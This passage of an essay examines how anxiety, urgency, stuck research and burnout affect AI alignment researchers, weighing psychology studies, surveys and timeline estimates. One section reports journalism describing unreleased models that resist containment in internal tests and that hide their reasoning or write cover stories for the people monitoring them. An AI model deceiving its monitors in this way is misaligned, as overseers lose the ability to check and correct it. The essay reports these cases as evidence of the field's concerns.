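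These figures don't show that anxiety causes the poorer scores, since people who find concentration difficult may have more to be anxious about. Experiments that deliberately make people anxious could settle this, but their results conflict. *CPNE3 moderates the association between anxiety and working memory*, a genetics paper, notes that Moran found no consistent effect of induced anxiety and that a few studies found improvement. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of such experiments, reports that people waiting for an electric shock can repeat a string of digits as well as anyone. But frightening pictures and putting a hand in ice water do seem to reduce how much people can hold in mind.

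*Perseverative Negative Thinking, Self-Control, and Executive Functioning* (Lopez, Lohmann and colleagues, 2025) draws on the largest body of evidence and finds the smallest effect. It pooled 223 reports with 50,987 participants to measure how worry and *rumination* (going over past events again and again) relate to *executive functioning*, the group of abilities that includes working memory, inhibition and shifting between tasks. The correlation was −0.07, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation, and it stayed small after correcting for unreliable tests.

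Some of the studies measured people twice, so Lopez and colleagues could test whether worry at the first measurement predicted worse executive functioning at the second, after adjusting for people's starting level. The estimate was −0.08, with a range from −0.17 to zero. It came from only six samples with 503 people, so the data are about as consistent with a small harm as with no harm. There was better evidence that symptoms of anxiety and depression predict later worry (0.17) and that worry predicts later symptoms (0.11).

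These findings all come from tasks that take minutes. Lukasik's participants finished all ten tests in an hour and a half on average. A theorist has months, and can write on a whiteboard what they can't hold in their head, so a small loss of working memory should matter less. But months of worry can ruin a person's sleep, and digit tests don't measure whether someone still notices that a problem resembles one from another field. The laboratory evidence makes it plausible that anxiety impairs thinking modestly, but it provides very little information about the size of the effect in research.

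### A loop that nobody has tested

A stuck alignment researcher could get caught in a loop that a stuck number theorist would escape:

1. Months pass without a unit of progress.
2. The researcher takes this as evidence that alignment will fail and that a catastrophe is more likely.
3. The thought makes them worry more.
4. Worry leaves less capacity for the problem, so progress becomes less likely still.

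This is a hypothesis. No study seems to have followed alignment researchers to test it, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

The second step contains some sound reasoning. If alignment is hard enough to fail, then more people will get stuck on it, so getting stuck is evidence of a kind. But it is weak evidence, because most people who attempt hard problems get stuck whatever happens in the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dan had a 90% chance of a fruitless year in a world heading for catastrophe and an 80% chance in a world that avoids one. Starting from 30%, his estimate after the fruitless year should be:

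(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

So a wasted year should change his estimate by less than three percentage points. But if he remembers the year every morning and counts it again each time, after ten mornings his estimate would be at 58%, though he had learned nothing since the first.

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspects that something like this happens to a whole community. A friend of Valentine's compared talk about the AI threat to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025. The comparison is a useful warning about feelings, but it doesn't show that the alarm of late 2026 is only a repetition. Since Valentine wrote, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,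 and people who became more worried after that were responding to something new.

The third step doesn't follow automatically either, as Erin shows. The fourth depends on the effect that Lopez and colleagues found to be tiny. *Associations between anxiety and working memory components in clinically evaluated children* describes a tighter version from the theoretical literature, in which anxiety uses up attention, and the lack of attention then makes worries harder to drop. It also mentions the rival idea that anxiety motivates people to compensate for the lost attention.

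There is more support for a simpler loop, in which worry and distress feed each other over time and take up hours. If Dan spends two hours of an eight-hour day on the news, he loses a quarter of it, which is enough to explain why he gets less done, even if his working memory is unaffected. He might also start to avoid the camera problem because it reminds him of what he is afraid of.

People anxious about AI risk can also mistake signs of mental health problems for failures of discipline or productivity. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, a first-person account by someone early in their career who is trying to get into AI safety, makataomu (2026) describes doing this repeatedly. They also put off writing the post for about six months, partly because timelines seemed short. Someone who blames poor discipline will respond by pushing harder, and the extra effort may keep their output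 respectable enough to hide the problem for a while. This is one person's testimony, from outside the main research centres.

### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio's spring 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers is the closest thing to a psychological profile of the field. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. Most were under 30, the great majority were men, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, so many had hardly had time for a long period without progress.

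Respondents filled in a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, along with scales for moral values, risk-taking, self-control and a few other things. They then rated statements about the field twice, first by their own view and then by what they guessed the community believed. A fuller write-up, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, compares the respondents with about 250 members of the effective altruism movement.

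The researchers scored higher than the general population on *neuroticism*, a tendency to feel negative emotions easily and strongly. They also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but the difference was largest for neuroticism. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may draw people to AI safety and may also keep them from bold, risky research, but the survey tested neither idea. Surveys have produced conflicting results about whether effective altruists are more or less neurotic than average, which is a reason for caution about a single result from a related community.

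More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which fits their doubts about whether the field was on track. They were still more hopeful about making significant progress before human-level general AI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be. This hope is compatible with their doubts, since significant progress can fall well short of a solution. Respondents also misjudged their colleagues' views on timelines. Most did not expect human-level general AI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did.

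In both cases, people thought the community was more alarmed than the respondents were. Perhaps gloomy researchers post more, or hopeful ones feel foolish expressing hope in public. If Dan had taken his colleagues' apparent gloom in 2024 as further evidence of doom, he would have been relying partly on gloom they didn't feel. But their actual hopefulness wasn't strong evidence that alignment would go well either, since it was an opinion about the same uncertain future.

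The leaders of alignment organisations stood out as optimistic by temperament, agreeing more with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist", which don't mention AI. AE Studio concludes that real belief in good outcomes is an important motivation for good leaders. That may be so, but founding an organisation that survives could make anybody more optimistic, and funders may prefer cheerful applicants. Optimists whose organisations closed would also be missing from the group of leaders.

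A one-time survey of volunteers can't distinguish between such explanations. Anxious people may enter the field, the field may make people anxious, or anxious members may be more likely to answer a long questionnaire. The last effect alone could be large. If 30% of researchers were highly anxious and they answered twice as often as everyone else, they would make up 46% of the sample. The survey would also miss people who had burned out and left, which would make anxiety look less common than it is. To separate cause from effect, a study would have to measure people before they entered the field and keep measuring them, including those who quit.

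There seems to be no newer survey of this kind, so the evidence about the mood in late 2026 is mainly journalism. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They describe unreleased models that are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher expects models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

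OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests. The Axios report is good evidence of serious alarm inside both companies, but we can't tell from it how common that alarm is. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources are a small part of two large workforces. The report is also a reason not to treat anxiety about AI as a simple error of thinking, since the people in it have specific events to worry about.

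### Whether fear helps

The main benefit of fear is that it can direct people towards what matters. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. In The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Coxon says there is "a strong chance" that AI will end humanity in the near term unless development slows soon, a warning that might have gone unread in a calm memo. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

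Laboratory research also offers some support. Worry makes people try harder, and Lukasik and colleagues describe a theory in which moderate stress improves performance while very low or very high stress harms it. But that theory concerns brief stress during a test, so applying it to two years of work on the camera problem would be a stretch.

Coxon's case shows that fear can move somebody to warn others. Fixing the problem takes longer, and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, describes an industry struggling to act on its own warnings. Security experts interviewed by Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic. A reader can agree with them about oversight and still think that fear got people to listen.

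Fear is less useful to Dan. It may well have brought him into alignment research, and it might rightly move him again if he learned that his problem no longer mattered. But he has already chosen a problem he considers important, and being frightened again each evening doesn't help him tell a diamond from a hack. It may also push him towards whatever looks quickest, particularly if he has a deadline in mind.

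Strong fear can also stop people from working altogether. According to the Korean news article *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026), the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute had gone on leave because of mental health difficulties. The article links such cases to the strain of studying AI's dangers directly, but so few absences can't show how much of the strain came from the subject and how much from overwork.

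## Urgency and the cost of patience

*Urgency* can mean that little time is left, or the feeling that little time is left. Christiano, who heads ARC, made a claim of the first kind in November 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These are claims about the world that may be wrong, but practical proposals follow from them, such as that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models from being stolen.

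*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a post from late 2022, opens with its author crying at night about the end of the world ("Short timelines. Tick. Tick.") and dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment, with the theme from *Rocky* playing.

A person can believe that time is short without feeling hurried, or feel hurried without believing it. Erin, who read the Axios story and went back to work, could accept Christiano's estimate and still sleep well. Somebody who expects superintelligence in 2050 can feel hurried all day, perhaps because a grant runs out in June, or because everyone at lunch talks as if the end were near. A short deadline is a reason to choose one project over another. Feeling hurried mostly changes how a person works. They work later, take fewer holidays and prefer whatever will be finished soonest. People often go from believing in a short deadline to adopting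 these habits without any argument that the deadline justifies them.

### The case against patience

A calm person can make the case against patience, because it needs only the deadline:

1. The hardest alignment problems take many years of study.
2. AI may become dangerous before those years are up.
3. Unfinished work will be useless when that happens.
4. Researchers should therefore drop slow work and do something quicker.

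Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long specialised in alignment theory, illustrates the first step with a toy model. Suppose that every leading researcher has a different approach, and that each approach would succeed after 30 years of study. Whether the field has one such researcher or a hundred who start together, it finishes 30 years after they start, and researchers who join later don't bring the date forward.

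Soares thinks alignment is somewhat like this because its researchers don't "stack". A talented newcomer usually sets off in a new direction and does little to speed up anyone else. He guesses that good assistants might double one person's speed, which would still leave 15 years in the model. He calls the model crappy and grants that real approaches differ in length, so extra people help at least a little. His evidence that researchers don't stack is his impression of a small field and his several failed attempts to get leading researchers to work in the same direction.

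In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that the bottleneck is serial work, which has to happen in sequence and can't be divided among many people. He concludes that speeding up AI to get more of the shareable work done is a bad trade. His argument supports protecting the time available, but it doesn't support changing approach often. In the toy model, somebody who changes approach every year is certain to fail, because they never get past the first year of work that takes thirty. But if the deadline is ten years away, everybody fails, however patient they are. Soares's own organization, MIRI, has since given up most of its research for lack of time.

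### Five years against a series of short projects

Real choices are less stark than that, and a small calculation helps. Imagine a researcher who can start a five-year programme with a 20% chance of solving an important problem if she finishes it. Her alternative is a series of one-year projects, each with a 1% chance of doing equal good. The programme is worth nothing if time runs out before the end. Let *s* be her chance of getting through any given year, and assume that it stays constant. Her chance of having all five years is then s⁵, and her chances of success are roughly:

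five-year programme: 0.20 × s⁵  
one-year projects: 0.01 × (s + s² + s³ + s⁴ + s⁵)

| Risk of running out of time, per year | Chance of having five years | Five-year programme | One-year projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 40% | 8% | 3.0% |
| 33% | 13% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 5% | 1% | 1.2% |

The slow programme is much the better bet in the first row and slightly the worse one in the last. It is still better in the middle row, which applies Christiano's one-in-three figure to every year, though he doesn't do this himself. The two plans break even when the chance of having five years is a little over 6%, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 42%.

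Informed people disagree about the deadline enough to affect the researcher's choice. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If we spread Erdil's figure evenly over two years and extend it at the same rate, the researcher has a 57% chance of getting her five years, and the programme is clearly the better choice. If the chance of an explosion before 2029 is exactly 50%, she has about an 18% chance of getting them, and the programme is still better, by 3.5% to 2%. The short projects are better only once the chance of an explosion before 2029 reaches about two in three. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, so his estimate may well be above that.

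These results depend heavily on invented inputs. If a one-year project has a 2% chance instead of 1%, the short projects also come out ahead in the middle row, 3.5% to 2.6%. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 2% for an alignment project, and a researcher who loves her programme will find it easy to believe the 20% figure.

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers the opposite extreme. If a researcher is convinced that nothing she could do soon would lower the risk, the 1% becomes zero, and the long project is the better choice even if a catastrophe will probably interrupt it. The logic is fine, but it requires her to rule out every quick approach, which few people are in a position to do.

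The constant risk is another simplifying assumption. The danger could be concentrated in the next two years, or a treaty could give researchers ten more years. A real researcher can look at her results after one year and change course, which makes starting the programme less risky than the table implies. The table also counts a success as equally valuable whenever it comes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing the probability of each timeline together with the impact a given strategy would have in it, and disputes the common view that work aimed at short timelines obviously has more impact.

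### Whether rest is a betrayal

Some people draw a much harsher conclusion from the deadline than "choose quick projects". A commenter under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* describes it, with the refrain "THE WORLD WILL STILL BURN". Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. If AI destroys the world, nothing else will have meant anything.
2. Lowering that risk is therefore the only thing that matters now.
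3. Any hour spent on something else is wasted, and a day off with one's family betrays the future.

The commenter thinks this traps people who also believe they aren't good enough to make a difference. This is one observer's description of how other people think, and nobody seems to have checked how many alignment researchers reason this way.

The first step is false as stated. A catastrophe in 2030 would not make a happy evening in 2026 worthless to the people who had it. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that humanity's survival matters so much more than an evening that the evening hardly counts. The objection that one evening's work hardly counts either does not defeat this claim, because with billions of lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk would outweigh an evening off.

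But even the weaker version, which infers the value of an extra hour from the importance of the goal, works only if useful output keeps rising with hours and strain. People who use the argument don't fully believe that it does, since they sleep and know that someone who has been awake for three days can't do mathematics. That leaves the empirical question of when more effort starts to make the work worse.

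Defending rest only as a way to get more done also carries a risk. A person who accepts that defence has to justify every evening off by the next day's output, which makes it harder to rest.

### What pressure does to creative work

The evidence comes from other occupations and from laboratories, and most of it concerns pressure rather than hours. *Creativity under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002) draws on daily diaries from 177 employees. They worked on 22 project teams, and many were in IT (Melymuka, *Beating the clock*). Under extreme time pressure, people were unlikely to think creatively when they felt they were on a treadmill or on autopilot.

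In *Time Pressure at Work*, Amabile describes being on a treadmill as running all day to keep up with many demands, often unrelated, without making progress on the most important work. She thinks low to moderate pressure is generally best for creativity. She found some people who were very creative under high pressure, but they almost always felt "on a mission", with a truly urgent deadline, an important project and protection from other demands.

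Amabile and colleagues give the example of Apollo 13. Engineers on the ground had to design an air filter that the astronauts could build from what was on board. They worked with an identical set of materials, considered everything down to the cover of a flight manual, and designed an ugly filter that saved the lives of the three astronauts.

An alignment researcher may feel just as strongly that the mission is real, but if she is stuck, her situation is mostly different. The engineers knew what the filter had to do and what they could build it from, while she doesn't know what a solution would look like. She probably also has grant reports to write. The diary study suggests that she would gain more from a few protected mornings than from a stronger sense of doom, and *Creativity and Time Pressure* (2014) quotes the researchers' advice to managers to guard such blocks of time "ruthlessly".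 But diaries can't show cause and effect. A project that is going badly could both make people feel rushed and leave them short of ideas.

In *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity*, Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010) pooled 76 experiments with 82 independent samples. The effect of stress depended on its type and strength. People who expected mild evaluation of their work were more creative than people who expected none, but strong evaluation made people less creative. The less control people had, the less creative they were. That finding is uncomfortable for alignment, where hardly any individual researcher has control over the deadline.

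A newer meta-analysis, *The double-edged sword of stress* (2025), found that stress reduced creativity by 0.20 standard deviations on average, so a calm person would be more creative than a stressed one about 56% of the time. Being judged by others had no significant effect overall, but tests and the most severe forms of social threat did reduce creativity. These are small effects from brief tasks, so they are weak evidence that worry keeps a theorist from having good ideas.

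Studies of ordinary job performance are consistent with this. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples totaling 35,265 employees. On average, each of the seven sources of stress it examined, including overload, job insecurity and not knowing what one's role requires, was associated with worse performance.

LePine, Podsakoff and LePine distinguish *hindrance stressors*, such as red tape and office politics, from *challenge stressors*, such as a heavy but worthwhile workload. Hindrances harmed performance in every way tested. Challenges helped performance directly and by raising motivation, but they also caused strain, which offset some of the gain. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, found a similar split among 342 employee-supervisor pairs. Time pressure was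 associated with less creativity when it led to burnout and more creativity when it led people to reshape their own jobs.

A demanding goal can help, but the strain that comes with it is a downside. It isn't generally true that more strain means more output. The studies don't establish how many hours a day an alignment researcher should work.

A deadline can still justify a sprint. Someone with a clear task and six weeks to do it might reasonably give up their weekends, as the Apollo engineers would have. A researcher who faces a one-in-three risk each year that time will run out is in a different position. Even on that frightening view, she has a 54% chance of still having time after 18 months, so she would be unwise to work at a pace that would burn her out by then.

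### When AI does the research

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve well even approximately. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of it, along with hundreds of other results. Moshkovitz's husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that their nine-year-old son taunted her about the robot that had solved the problem of her whole career. She found OpenAI's paper close to unreadable and its central construction "alien craziness", and she still thinks a more natural proof may exist. Seven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another conjecture on the same day. Aaronson describes that conjecture in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

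A stuck alignment theorist could easily conclude there is no point in spending five years on a problem an AI may solve in a weekend. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

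Patel concedes that AI has been better at settling well-defined questions than at coming up with new theories, but thinks this matters little for AI development, where companies mainly want to know which recipe produces a smarter model. It matters more for alignment theory. The diamond problem, for example, still has no agreed mathematical statement, so it needs the kind of thinking that Patel says AI is worse at. Automation could therefore bring the deadline closer before it helps theorists much.

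The best direct evidence on alignment work has the same limit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to do the same, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But all ten failures had public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say they left out harder-to-supervise work, such as eliciting latent knowledge. The eight-hour limit also means the comparison doesn't show what a person might find in five years.

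In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects this gap to last for a while. Agents can already design and run many experiments, but conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no standard for measuring progress. People should therefore prioritize work that complements the agents, such as deciding what the agents should measure.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, one researcher on a project by the alignment startup Resolution worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for turning a difficult piece of mathematics into computer-checked form. Agents then carried out the plan in about a week, for about $135,000. The plan closely followed existing literature, which a pre-paradigmatic problem doesn't have.

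Vladimir Nesov defends slow theoretical research more directly in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that even a very incomplete theory may be useful once AIs can do research, because they will be easier to direct along a line of research that people already partly understand. He thinks this applies especially to *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it is to have goals and make decisions.

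If he is right, the table needs another term for the value of unfinished work. In its last row, the five-year programme trails the short projects by less than 0.2 percentage points. It would come out ahead if the researcher ran out of time but her notes made AI researchers 0.2 points more likely to solve the problem before it is too late. This assumes the short projects don't leave equally useful notes.

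The argument, like Christiano's hopes, depends on a period in which AI is good enough to finish the theory and people can still control and check what it does. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. He also thinks people will quite likely lose control at some point during it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that AI could add millions of person-years of work in a few years, but leaves the planning, supervision and checking to people. Checking takes serial human time, so Soares's bottleneck could return as a shorter delay.

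One commenter on Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that AI agents will pursue a theory only if they or the people directing them think it worth pursuing. Someone with an unpopular theory would then need to spend part of their time convincing the leaders of AI companies, or the work may come to nothing. Another commenter worries that handing AI agents a mistaken theory could entrench it, and suspects that researchers who have put years into slow work like Nesov's argument because it gives them a reason to carry on.

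That suspicion is fair, but it applies equally to a tired researcher who wants permission to stop. It seems more useful to decide which work still calls for patience than to settle whether patience in general is still worthwhile. Spending a year proving a clearly stated lemma is now a poor use of a researcher's time, since an AI may produce the proof within days. Working out which version of the two-camera problem resembles a real AI is a better candidate for slow human effort, at least until someone finds a way to tell whether an AI has done it well.

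## Interest, duty and burnout when effort brings no results

*Burnout* is a work-related state of exhaustion, detachment from the work and a sense of being ineffective. The psychologist Christina Maslach distinguished these three parts in the early 1980s, and most researchers still measure burnout with her questionnaire or an adaptation of it. The World Health Organization uses nearly the same three parts in its classification of diseases and attributes burnout to chronic work stress that has not been managed successfully. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) explains that burnout is not a medical condition and that the word should not be used for experiences outside work.

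Erin, who has been stuck on the two cameras since the spring, could burn out even though she never works late, is calm about the news and takes her weekends off. Suppose that by November she dreads the whiteboard. If she is only tired, a week of sleep should fix it. If she is bored, an unfamiliar problem should revive her interest within a morning. If she is burned out, she might come back rested from a two-week holiday and feel by Tuesday that nothing she does at work makes any difference, while still enjoying her friends and her choir. If she is depressed, she would probably enjoy the choir less too.

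Burnout is hard to tell apart from other conditions in practice, because exhaustion and loss of interest occur in several of them. The American Medical Association says it is important to rule out anxiety disorders, mood disorders and adjustment disorder (trouble coping with a change in one's life). A researcher can't do that alone from a list of three symptoms.

Feeling ineffective is especially hard to interpret in a stuck researcher, because the feeling may be accurate. A burned-out nurse who feels useless is usually wrong, and could think of the patients who went home. Erin correctly believes that she has produced nothing since April, but a burnout questionnaire would still count this as a symptom. Exhaustion is a better sign of burnout in her case, and perhaps detachment is too, though cynicism about a doubtful line of research can also be accurate.

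### Progress and mood

Erin can come back from each holiday rested and still have no evidence that her work achieves anything, because only a result can give her that. People could plausibly burn out this way even on forty hours a week, though nobody seems to have tested this on alignment researchers.

Interviews with 21 former doctoral students, 13 of whom had quit, cover a fairly similar situation. The students who finished differed from those who quit mainly in how much they felt they were moving forward, without too much distress, on a project that made sense to them. Support from fellow students generally helped, but did not distinguish the two groups. Those who quit may remember less progress than they made.

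The best-known evidence on progress and mood comes from the same diary research as Amabile's findings on time pressure. *The Worth of Small Wins* (Amabile and Kramer, 2019) describes nearly 12,000 diary entries by 238 people on 26 creative project teams in seven companies. At the end of each working day, people rated their mood, motivation and surroundings, and described one event that stood out. In an interview, Mind Tools' *The Progress Principle*, Amabile says that most of them did this for at least three or four months, and that they returned 75% of the forms. The researchers then sorted almost 64,000 events into categories.

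Amabile and Kramer compared each person's best days with the worst. People had made progress on 76% of their best days, which was far more common than any other kind of event. Setbacks were the most important events on the worst days. Most of the progress was small. One software engineer finally fixed a bug after nearly a week of trying. The colleagues who would have cared were out that day, and the engineer wrote of "rejoicing in my solitary smugness". Amabile and Kramer also report that setbacks affected people's state of mind two to three times as strongly as progress did.

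The 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people made progress on ordinary days. If they made progress on 60% of ordinary days, the best days would not be very unusual. It is also uncertain whether progress caused the good moods. A cheerful person may get more done, or may describe a mediocre day as progress, and the same person reported both the mood and the event. An analysis of 222 of the participants found that good moods tended to precede creative ideas by up to two days, and that people were also happy after having them. If both effects are real, a person without results loses some of the good mood that would help produce them. But in 15 diary entries, somebody became frustrated after repeated failures and then had a creative idea.

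Most of these employees were developing products, on projects that would end. The findings are decent evidence that people tend to have better days when they make small steps forward, but weak evidence about what happens to someone after a year without progress.

Amabile and Kramer also give a reason not to judge the importance of work by mood. They say the work has to be meaningful, but a person only needs to feel that it contributes to something worthwhile. Bob, who had small, tangible results on AI debate, should therefore have had better days than Alice, who understood the diamond problem but made no progress on it, even if debate turned out to be useless.

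A theorist has some say in what counts as a setback. According to Amabile and Kramer, the best managers treated setbacks matter-of-factly and asked what people could learn from them. In the research loop that Xu describes, an exact counterexample is a unit of progress. Somebody who finds one on Wednesday has had a productive day, even though it ruled out Monday's algorithm. Calling this progress is honest as long as the counterexample is new, so Erin can't count the single hack that fools both cameras as progress every week.

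### What learned helplessness does and does not explain

People who stop trying after many failures are often said to have *learned helplessness*, a term from experiments on dogs in 1967. Some dogs could end electric shocks by pressing a panel. Each had a partner that received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Later, the experimenters put the dogs in a box where jumping over a low barrier ended the shock. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks easily learned to jump, but their partners didn't.

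The original explanation was that the partners had learned that their actions made no difference. In symbols, an animal has no control when, for everything it could do,

P(shock ends | it acts) = P(shock ends | it does not act)

The formula seems to fit a stuck researcher if we replace "shock ends" with "a result this week". After eight months, Erin may think both probabilities are near zero.

Two of the psychologists behind that explanation now think they had it backwards. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, argue that prolonged shock alone makes animals passive, by activating serotonin neurons in the brainstem. When an animal learns that it can stop the shock, its prefrontal cortex dampens this reaction. The experience also protects the animal from becoming passive later, even when it can't escape the shocks.

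Solving a few hard problems before taking on one they may fail to solve may be good advice for researchers, but the animal research hardly supports it. The animals' passivity lasted only two or three days, so it can't explain a bad year. Most of the newer work used male rats, and having control did not protect females in the same way. Baratta and colleagues call their own extension of the findings to human therapy speculative.

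In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) gave unpleasant shocks and bursts of noise to some of 168 healthy young adults. Some of those participants could stop the shocks and noise by working out which key went with which shape, while for others the keys did nothing. People with control felt less helpless during the task, but their mood afterwards was no less depressed than the others'.

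Mood was more closely related to how much control people believed they had. Those who felt they had little control reported a larger rise in depressed feelings than those who felt they had a medium amount. Nearly half of the people whose keys did nothing thought they had at least some control, and this belief left them better off. The same illusion could keep a researcher working on an approach that won't work.

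Meier and colleagues also tried to protect some participants by raising their confidence. They falsely told these participants that they were among the best 10% at coping with negative events, and had them describe three difficult situations they had handled well. This didn't raise their confidence, and it had no effect on how they felt during or after the shocks.

Word puzzles are closer to research than shocks are. In some experiments, the experimenter gives people unsolvable anagrams and says they have solutions. *Exposure to Unsolvable Anagrams Impairs Performance on the Iowa Gambling Task* links this experience to worse decisions in a card game afterwards, and describes the theory that people who have learned to be helpless struggle even with problems they could solve. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* acknowledges the common criticism that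 the puzzles may leave people stressed rather than helpless.

How people respond to failure seems to depend a good deal on how they explain it. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, describe research on whether people blame themselves or their circumstances, whether they expect the cause to last, and whether they think it affects everything they do or only one area. They add that helplessness in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

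Erin can correctly say that no rule based on the two camera readings will work, but that conclusion is about one problem. Saying that she can't do research would be a much larger conclusion from the same eight months. Giving up on the two readings wouldn't be a sign of learned helplessness, because there is no working rule to find. It would be more worrying if she were offered a problem well within her ability and didn't try it.

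### Is hopelessness a cause or a symptom?

A post on burnout and depression in AI safety argues that the cause is usually a lack of hope rather than overwork, since people are working on something they don't expect to succeed and believe they will die if it fails. The author knows many people who took a few weeks or months off and then had the same problem. One reader replied that they had stayed away from AI safety for a few years but still thought about it.

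These are one person's observations, and the post gives no count of cases. People who recovered after a holiday have little reason to raise the subject again, so anyone who gives advice about burnout will hear mostly from those who didn't recover. Research on doctoral students links poor mental health to long hours, lack of control over the thesis and bad relations with supervisors. The post therefore doesn't show that working seventy hours a week is harmless.

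Lacking hope also differs from feeling ineffective. Erin may think alignment will probably go well, thanks to other people, and still feel worn down because she contributes nothing. Someone else may publish every few months and be convinced that none of their papers will matter. Both would call it burnout, but getting a result would help Erin much more than it would help the other person.

The post recognises that hopelessness can be a symptom of depression as well as a cause, and gives two tests:

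- Does the person also feel hopeless about plans that have nothing to do with AI safety? If most plans look hopeless, an underlying mood is probably affecting how the person sees all of them.
- Have the hopelessness and the depression come and gone together? If somebody gave alignment poor odds for years and felt fine, those odds probably didn't cause this autumn's depression.

The question about other plans needs some care with people who have short timelines. Someone who expects superintelligence next year may feel hopeless about a pension or a 25-year mortgage without being depressed. It is better to ask about something soon, such as whether cooking for friends on Saturday seems worth it.

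Dates are most useful when the two states began at different times. If both began in March, the timing alone can't show which caused the other, and the loss of a grant in February could have caused both. Memory is also unreliable, because people in a low mood more easily recall other low moods. Old messages or a diary would be better evidence than someone's recollection of how hopeful they felt two years ago.

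The post's weakest claim is that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to fix the problem if hopelessness is the cause. The advice depends on a correct diagnosis, which two questions can't guarantee. Somebody who has felt hopeless about nearly everything for several weeks should see a doctor before rethinking their research.

The post recommends that people whose hopelessness really is about the work first check whether it has a reasonable chance of helping, and stop if it doesn't. It advises those who still believe in a long shot to choose a version they enjoy from day to day, so that they will have had a good time even if it fails.

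### Wanting the problem and feeling obliged to solve it

*Self-determination theory*, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, sorts motives by how far people experience them as their own. People may do something because it interests them, or because of pressure from rewards, other people's expectations or shame. Having no clear reason at all is called *amotivation*. A goal that began as outside pressure can become a person's own, so a duty need not feel like pressure. If Dan says he ought to stay in alignment, his reason might be that he has thought about it and cares what happens to his family, or that he would be ashamed to tell his friends he had left.

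One commenter on the 2022 post about alignment culture discussed earlier makes a similar distinction among newcomers who don't yet seem very good at the work. Some are excited and would stick with it for years, and the commenter can imagine them improving and is glad for them if they find it fulfilling. The commenter worries much more about people who join out of a vague sense of obligation and feel no excitement, and suspects that creative research needs some enthusiasm. The "world will still burn" comment was a reply to this, and its author thinks the obligation isn't vague at all.

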